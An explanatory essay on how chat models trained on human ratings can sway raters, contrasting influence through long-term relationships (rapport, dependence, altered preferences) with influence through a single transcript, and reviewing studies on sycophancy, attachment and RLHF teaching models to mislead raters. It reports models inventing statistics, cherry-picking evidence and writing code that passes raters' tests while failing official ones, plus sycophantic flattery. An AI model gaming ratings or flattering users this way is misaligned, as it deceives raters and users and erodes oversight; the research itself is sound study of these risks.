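# Relationship and content as two ways an AI can influence the people who rate it

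## How human ratings train chat models, and two ways to sway a rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A newly built language model can only continue text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Developers use RLHF, among other methods, to make it answer instead. People rate samples of the model's output, and developers adjust the model to produce more output like the samples that were rated highly.

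A rating, though, records what somebody thought of an answer, and a person can think well of a bad answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of the method to language models, warned that such training gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks of the rating process. A chat model can raise a person's opinion of its answers without improving them in two broad ways. It can change the person over weeks of contact so that they judge it more kindly, or it can produce a conversation that reads better than it is. Developers often have one person converse with the model and another do the rating, which may well block one of these ways while leaving the other open.

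### From a rating to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training method that most later ones are based on. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked between four and nine candidate replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

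Having people rank every reply throughout training would be hopelessly slow, so the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices and stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, $r$. The usual assumption linking these numbers to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability

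$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include whether a reply is true or useful, so if contractors lean towards confident replies, those replies get higher scores, whether or not they deserve them.

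In the last stage the language model receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets the reward model's score for it, and an algorithm nudges the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximised, roughly,

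$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same thing for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the contractors, and enough optimisation against an approximation turns up replies that score well for bad reasons. The episode, meaning the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward, ended after a single reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT, with reward signals from a variety of sources: sample replies, rate them, make the higher-rated ones more likely.

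Human ratings are noisy. The contractors whose ratings trained the InstructGPT model agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Random disagreement mostly averages out over many comparisons, but a leaning that many raters share does not. Much of what a reward model learns seems to be shared: when Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. Optimisation then pushes the chat model towards these shared preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes stronger optimisation as shifting selection deeper into the tail of top-scoring replies. There, a leaning too slight to notice in an average pair of replies can decide which one wins.

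Developers no longer rely only on human ratings for this kind of training. They now also generate training data from written specifications of how a model should behave. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how everyday chatbot use can disempower people, describes human feedback as still central.

### Who does the judging

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that professional workforces supply the ratings for the most popular models. For the InstructGPT project, OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors as raters. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what the customer had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could get this wrong, since they had not written the prompts themselves. This arrangement, in which the rater reads the transcript but took no part in the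 conversation, is rater-user separation.

Users also rate replies. Many chat products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply, or occasionally show two replies and ask which is better. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies have good reason to like this feedback, because it costs them nothing and tracks customer satisfaction. OpenAI added it to the reward for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some workers both chat with a model and rate it, like the crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), who talked with Anthropic's model and picked the better of two replies at each turn.

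John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT work, thinks that it matters whether the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply, and that too few people have studied the question. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes his guess that sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or flattery) probably results when the same person does both. Lambert also notes that separating the roles makes it impractical to collect ratings over a live conversation, because someone must pick a reply before the next message can follow.

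There is some evidence that ratings depend on who gives them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how far each reply in three public datasets sided with the user. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The margin was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on replies to their own prompts, 10.6 among Anthropic's crowdworkers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid, where agreeing is usually wrong, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4, and the Community Alignment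 annotators slightly disfavoured it.

The spread is large on one slice of the data, but the overall preference is weak, and ties are the most common result in all three datasets. The datasets also differ in their prompts, competing models and instructions, so nobody can attribute the gap to whether the rater was also the user. The ratings do depend on whom the developers ask and what they ask for.

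### The trusted adviser and the stranger's brief

Suppose a woman has kept the same financial adviser for fifteen years. The adviser recommends a fund, and she signs after glancing at the first page. If a stranger had shown her the same page, she would have asked about the fees. Her long relationship with the adviser changed her decision. This is relationship-mediated influence, which means changing a judge's later verdicts by changing the judge over repeated contact.

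Content-mediated influence changes a judge's verdict on a transcript through the transcript's substance and presentation. For example, a committee might approve a brief from a consultant none of its members has met because the brief is clear, the charts are good, and the one shaky assumption is in an appendix. Much of this influence is proper, since a sound argument also works through content. It becomes a problem in feedback gaming, where a model gets high ratings by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work; links look like evidence, and few people click on them.

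One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the same judge would give the same verdict on the same words without any earlier contact with the model. If not, the verdict was partly due to the relationship. By this test a compliment in a single reply counts as content, however warm it is, because it needs no history. But it is addressed to the user, so a contractor who later reads "what a perceptive question" sees someone else being complimented. Outside raters therefore differ from users in two ways, because they have no history with the model and are not the person it is talking to. If an experiment finds that the two groups rate replies differently, either difference could be the cause.

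Influence through a relationship takes three forms: rapport, dependence and altered preferences. Rapport is liking and trust. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may become attached to a chatbot, feel indebted to it or want to please it, much as they do with friends, and that this closeness impairs judgement. Dependence develops when someone hands one assistant a growing share of their work and decisions, which leaves them with less practice at checking it and more to lose by concluding that it is no good.

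Altering a person's preferences means changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, its best strategy could be to soothe her worries about her health. Alice would then end up eating badly but content, which would have appalled her earlier self, and she would sincerely give the assistant a high rating.

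All three take time and a particular sort of contact. From social psychology Kirk and colleagues take three features of a close relationship: each party's behaviour affects how things go for the other, the relationship would lose its character if someone else stepped in, and past exchanges shape later ones. They argue that the user's perception of these features is what counts, whatever is or isn't going on in the machine. A contractor who reads a stranger's transcript and moves on to the next has little of this. (A contractor who rates the same model for months has perhaps a bit more.)

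### Having an effect, and being rewarded for it

People often confuse whether a chat model changes the people who use it with whether training rewards the model for changing them. Suppose a developer has contractors rate single replies in an office, then releases the finished model to a million customers, some of whom grow very fond of it. Their fondness is a real effect and may be a harmful one, but if no customer's opinion ever enters the ratings, training did not reward the model for causing it.

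Carroll and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let $\theta_t$ stand for everything in a person at time $t$ that bears on how they evaluate things: preferences, beliefs, mood. Let $\pi$ be the AI's way of behaving (its policy) and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ a policy of doing nothing. The AI influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

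that is, if the person develops differently from how they would have developed without it. An incentive for influence is a property of the training objective, and it exists when every policy that does best by that objective changes the person in this sense. By the first definition nearly any useful chatbot influences its users, and a good tutor had better. The second is much more demanding.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a looser definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where an incentive for a behaviour exists if that behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training. On a causal diagram, there must be a path from the model's actions, through the change in the person, to the reward. They add that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because training may be too short or the model too weak to find it. A model can also learn manipulative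 habits without an incentive, by imitating manipulative text that people wrote. Separation, which roughly aims to cut the path from the user's changed mind to the reward, would not prevent habits learned this way.

A model can learn to game its ratings without intending to. If some of its replies happen to contain something that pleases the rater, those replies score better, and training makes the next version of the model produce more of them. Carroll and colleagues treat intent as separate from incentive. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that favor short-term rewards, such as good ratings, over the person's long-term well-being. They think it may be most worrying where neither the system nor the user intends it.

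*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji. Users did so for about one message in a thousand, often to close a conversation on a friendly note. The team tested two versions of a chat model trained partly on this reward with live users. The version that weighted hearts more heavily drew 28% more of them than a baseline trained without the reward. Weighting the reward too heavily, however, led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Affectionate goodbyes had accompanied hearts in the data, so they scored well and training produced more of them, which explains the sign-offs without assuming any plan to extract hearts.

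In that case the users themselves gave the hearts that supplied the reward, so anything the model did to them, in one reply or over many months, could affect the reward. If a stranger does the rating instead, the users may grow just as fond of the model, but their fondness no longer determines the score. The stranger sees only the transcript, which can still be misleading. Which kind of influence does separating raters from users remove from the reward, and which does it leave?

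## How repeated contact changes a judge

Keeping users' opinions out of the reward removes the effects of a relationship only if relationships change opinions. Relationships between people do, and it seems obvious that relationships with chatbots would too, but until 2025 most experiments on how chatbots influence people lasted a single conversation. Researchers have since followed thousands of people over days, weeks and, in one case, nearly three months of use. Their results only partly fit the story of the trusted adviser.

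### Rapport: a month with a friendlier model

A model builds rapport by joking, asking about the user's week and claiming to care about the reply. A user who has come to like it may then read a vague answer charitably and dismiss a mistake as a slip.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what this manner does to people over a month. (Kirk also led the earlier paper on socioaffective alignment.) The team used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights are public, so they could alter its workings directly. They collected thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding it. From these they learned a vector $v$. Adding it to the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, makes the first kind of reply more probable,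 and subtracting it makes the second kind more probable. During a conversation the activations $a$ at one layer became

$$a' = a + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the model joked, professed feelings and claimed experiences of its own. At $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced something similar, but in simulated conversations a user who asked for a different manner could easily talk an instructed model out of its role. The steered model hardly budged.

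In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses between −1 and 1. They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

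In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen about 0.17 points a session as people got used to them, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen 0.19. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions scored only 0.2 points higher on helpfulness, well within the margin of error, and that difference didn't change with time.

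Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week, a measure the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be a reaction to the ending. At the end of the study, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the short study, which had a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

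Kirk and colleagues interpret this using addiction research's distinction between liking (the pleasure an experience gives) and wanting (the drive to have it again). The two usually rise and fall together. In this trial, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

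This fits poorly with the idea that a relationship leads to good ratings, because attachment grew while the rating advantage shrank. If those daily engagement scores had been the reward, the friendly model's advantage would have been largest on the first day, before much of a relationship could form. An advantage that doesn't depend on earlier contact counts as content-mediated influence, and a month of contact removed more than half of it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. On these numbers, a developer who asked new people for ratings every day would reward friendliness more than one who asked the same people repeatedly.

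This finding has two limits. The participants were paid to keep coming back, but ordinary users can drop a chatbot they tire of, so the long-term users who remain to give ratings are probably fonder of it than this sample was. Also, a rating after each chat mostly measures liking. A developer who rewarded return visits or renewed subscriptions would be rewarding something closer to wanting, which did grow.

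Developers had meanwhile been releasing friendlier models. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model behaved like the steered Llama at a dose of about 0.28. In the trial, both appeal and attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the full dose put people off.

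### Memory mattered less than contact

Giving a model memory of its users did not help it win them over faster in this trial. People noticed the memory (they scored the model 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember, against 33 without memory), but they found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful. They did see it as slightly more of a friend. Relationship-seeking models without memory also struck people as remembering more, by 13 points. This fits the earlier suggestion that what matters in such a relationship is how it looks to the user.

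*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar result. For five days, 992 people talked with a model about their personal relationships. The model either remembered previous sessions, had a profile of the person drawn from a questionnaire, or knew nothing about them. Participants felt closer to the model with each session, by about the same amount in all three groups. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness also rose, by around 0.14 points a session.

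In this study, quality ratings rose with repeated contact, whereas the helpfulness scores from Kirk's participants stayed flat for a month. Participants may still have been learning what to ask during the five days, and the topic also changed daily. The study had no comparison group that could show whether ratings rose because participants became better at using the AI or because they became more lenient.

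### Three weeks of agreement

Friendliness and flattery are hard to separate. The share of test items on which Kirk's steered model gave sycophantic answers rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, published in May 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues varied agreement while holding tone constant. In their three-week study, they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that automatic approval could do harm.

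Participants rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more willing to act on its advice. These advantages appeared early and did not grow. The only session rating that rose over time was how well people felt the AI understood them. It rose slightly with the neutral version but faster with the sycophantic one, even though the researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation.

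For a developer using such ratings, the helpfulness result is the more troubling of the two. Kirk's participants did not find a warm manner more helpful, while Ibrahim's found agreement helpful in situations chosen to make agreement risky. But a model can agree with someone in its first reply. Three weeks of contact made people feel better understood but did not widen the gap in helpfulness scores, so most of the distortion in those scores seems to have come from what the model said rather than from its history with the user.

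### Dependence, and what a track record teaches

People can come to depend on a model without growing fond of it, and a user who no longer checks its answers will miss its mistakes. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could consult the model between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. Discussing emotional matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 points for a relationship-seeking manner. The gap between the two topics also widened, from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. In Akbulut's study, too, people became a little more willing to take the model's advice with each session.

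These are reports of habits, though, and a person may rely on an assistant because it has proved reliable. To tell whether experience makes people more lenient or just better informed, researchers have to control how good the assistant is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for a wrong answer every time with others. Some experiments included a third group that got a mixture. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how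 often participants changed their minds.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. A model with a perfect record then won the fifth argument 95% of the time, one with a mixed record won 80% of the time, and one that had been wrong four times in a row still won 61% of the time. When the model with the perfect record argued for a false answer on the fifth question, it succeeded in 96% of cases, though there were only 24. This is close to what happens with the fund adviser, whose good past service gets a bad recommendation accepted.

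In the second experiment, nobody found out the correct answers, and the three models won at similar rates (90%, 88% and 89%) regardless of their records. A third experiment, with 420 students, randomised whether students received feedback and ended with the question each student had most confidently answered correctly. With feedback, the reliable model talked 67% of students out of their correct answer and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

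People learned very little from contact alone. They mostly seemed to trust the model from the start and to lose that trust if they caught it making mistakes. In the fourth experiment, the model won 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had any record, and 90% after four correct answers, but the rise was not statistically significant. An unplanned comparison that better balanced true and false claims did show an increase, from 74% to 90%. A mixed record cut the figure to 55%.

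A message that just stated the answer, without any conversation, also persuaded more students when its source had a good record (25%) than when it didn't (6%). Jones and colleagues therefore think people may have learned whether the source was reliable, without needing rapport. The experiments provide little evidence about real attachment because the five short chats took place in one sitting.

A regular user who finds out how the advice turned out knows something that a stranger reading one transcript does not, and may rightly be harsher on an assistant with a poor record. This complicates the case against letting regular users judge. Without that feedback, a user may accept a wrong answer even if they have no relationship with the assistant, because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people usually consult a chatbot about things they don't already know.

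An assistant doesn't need a warm manner to persuade people, and warmth may even make it less persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a single-session experiment with 407 people in which an assistant argued against experts' recommendations. The neutral version, which did not tailor its arguments to the user's context, was the most persuasive.

### Altered preferences

Nobody has tested a case like Alice the dieter's, but some of the trials measured shifts in what people want. In Kirk's trial, participants who talked with a relationship-seeking model for a month rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future almost 6 points higher than those who talked with a relationship-avoiding one. A single session had no detectable effect a month later.

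Ibrahim's participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assigned AI and to close friends and family. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People assigned the sycophantic AI also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), although they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers' explanation is that being understood effortlessly raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

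If so, it might also raise the standard for other assistants. Someone who has come to expect warm agreement could sincerely mark down a brisk, accurate reply that they would have welcomed a month earlier. Researchers could test this guess by having people compare the same pairs of replies before and after a month with one assistant. The trials instead asked people about their feelings, their intentions and the assistant they had been using.

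There is better evidence on whether a familiar assistant can gradually change someone's political views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. Over those weeks, the platform's average rating rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of five, and trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 users to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever it had an opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

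Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The main problem was that the subject seldom came up, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But even those who did hear the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068. Users who had trusted the platform beforehand shifted more than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

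The comparison mixes familiarity with dose, since a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues recruited people with no history on the platform for one persuasive conversation on basic income. These strangers' views moved by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the platform's two underlying models and 0.82 with the other. The samples and set-ups differed, so this is not a clean test, but it shows no sign that three months' acquaintance made people easier to persuade.

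Getting to know the chatbot did not make people especially forgiving of it. Those in the covert group rated it as slightly more biased than those with the ordinary version did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### The engineer who tested LaMDA

Prolonged contact can also change what people believe a model is. After four weeks, Kirk's participants who used a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious than those who used a relationship-avoiding one, by about 5 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

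Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking with the company's LaMDA chatbot in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech. He became concerned when it started talking about its rights and personhood (BigDATAwire, *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient*, 2022). In June 2022 he published transcripts and said that LaMDA thought and felt like a human child (Prater, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, 2022). He also told reporters that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, 2022).

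Google put him on paid leave, saying he had leaked confidential information. It also said it had investigated his claims and found them baseless. In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, Kahn (2022) wrote that AI researchers outside the company were nearly unanimous in rejecting the claims.

Lemoine was both a user and a judge of LaMDA. He knew what kind of program it was and had set out to look for faults, yet he came to a conclusion that experts without his history with LaMDA rejected. The months of conversation may have influenced him, but his worries began with particular things the model wrote, and a model that discusses its own personhood might well impress some people on the first evening. His case alone isn't enough to separate the effects of the long contact, the model's words and the beliefs he brought with him. It does show that expertise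 and an instruction to be critical are not always enough to keep a tester detached.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users had been talking to for over a year, from most accounts. Users protested, and some cancelled their subscriptions. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 8 August to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August it was available to all paying users again (Willison, 2025). Altman maintained that GPT-5 was the better model, but he admitted that the company had underestimated how much certain traits of GPT-4o mattered to people, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription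 Cancellations*.

GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that OpenAI had set 13 February 2026 as the retirement date, saying that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model daily. That could still have meant about 100,000 people. Some of them flooded the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was appearing, and others tried to rebuild GPT-4o for themselves using OpenAI's developer interface. OpenAI said that it had considered users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when developing its newer models. Supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 found them asking OpenAI to at least release the model's weights (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

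In this case, users' attachment changed a decision within days, but the decision was about which model to sell, not how to rate a reply. It may also be better evidence of wanting than of liking, since people who would fight to keep a model won't necessarily score its answers any higher than they did a year before.

Attachment was not the protesters' only motive. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model and 13% a practical dependence on it, for instance in creative work. Many protesters also resented having the choice taken away from them. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users.

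It's also possible that the protesters were right about what suited them. They called the newer models cold, which could be accurate or could reflect the loss of something familiar. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes the complaint that the newer models lost empathy, but a model can be less pleasant company without being less empathetic. To find out how much of the preference came from the relationship, researchers would have to show the same unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and the newer models to devoted GPT-4o users and to people who had never used it. If both groups preferred the GPT-4o replies, the model's appeal would lie in its words.

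## How a single transcript misleads a rater

A contractor who rates a stranger's conversation has no relationship with the model but still has to decide whether the reply is good. They usually decide in a hurry, often on a subject they know little about, and with little evidence beyond the reply itself.

### What a rater can see

Suppose a user asked whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model answered with four tidy paragraphs, a firm conclusion and three references. To check the conclusion, the rater would have to look up both medicines and read the references, which might take half an hour. But they can see straight away that the answer is confident, thorough, well laid out and apparently supported by evidence, and this very likely affects the score.

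Going by such signs is often sensible, because people who know a subject do tend to write about it in more detail and with better sources. A sign is useful as long as it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $s$ is the sign, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(s\mid \text{right})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})}.$$

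Suppose 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers quote a source. A rater who thought an answer equally likely to be right or wrong should raise the odds that it is right to three to one, or a 75% chance, after seeing a quotation. Now suppose training rewards quotations, so the model begins to put them in its wrong answers too. Once 60% of wrong answers contain one, a quotation is no evidence that an answer is right. Raters who never learn which answers were wrong have no reason to change their habits, and will go on treating an answer with a quotation as 75% likely to be right.

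Studies of raters find that they rely on appearances. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on cues such as length and the number of references, and merged several scoring criteria into a few overall impressions. They missed contradictions and factual errors in dense answers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowdworkers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings on four criteria. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion. On consistency, meaning whether a summary agrees with its source, the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was −0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so their scores ran, if anything, opposite to the experts'.

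Experts also take shortcuts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tried a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one checked the citations without being prompted. According to the study, this was because most of them didn't know that language models invent citations, and they were short of time.

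### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test on real people of whether training on ratings teaches a model to exploit raters' weaknesses.

The researchers needed tasks with known right answers so that they could compare what raters approved with what was correct. One task was reading comprehension, from the QuALITY dataset. The model got a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. Several people working without a time limit had already determined which answer was right. The other task, from the APPS dataset, was to write a Python program to solve a given problem. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

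The team fine-tuned two small models (Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about seven billion parameters) to imitate good answers, then applied RLHF. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models separately: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how raters judged programs. The raters mostly wrote two or three simple tests for each program and ran them. The team therefore gave the model a reward of 1 whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

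In the human evaluation, thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the QuALITY answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each rater saw a question only once and didn't know whether the answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

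The raters in this experiment never conversed with a model, so they could not have grown attached to one. Any effect RLHF had on their verdicts came through the text, which makes the experiment a clean test of influence through content.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
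| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In Wen and colleagues' study, RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but raters approved of their answers more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. The researchers calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question.

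An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than chance. False acceptances alone can't explain it. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted would have raised overall approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only six points, so the raters must also have become worse at recognising right answers.

The raters put in the effort, using their full three minutes on both versions of the reading task. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The error rate went up for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three set-ups, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

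The Chatbot Arena row is the most relevant one for anyone thinking of replacing users with outside raters. The Arena votes came from people who had talked with the models they were judging, while the raters in the experiment had not. Training on those votes still produced arguments that fooled the raters, raising their false positive rate by 23.5 points. Arena voters don't know which models they are talking to, so they had little chance to form a relationship with them. The two groups probably just have the same weaknesses when they read.

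### How the answers worked

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the question, while the later ones looked convincing. On a question about who gains from open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the rater agreed, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support its answer, which misled even raters who went back to check. It argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, which exposed the error.

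Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier model's program failed the rater's tests.

The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow it relied on tests instead, and the model had learned to pass those tests. It also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

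Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had been nearly perfect at spotting sabotage that researchers deliberately trained into another model, but here it did little better than chance.

### A dispute about the cause

Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of this experiment with newer models, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran some of the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the effect might come from bugs. They had meant to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

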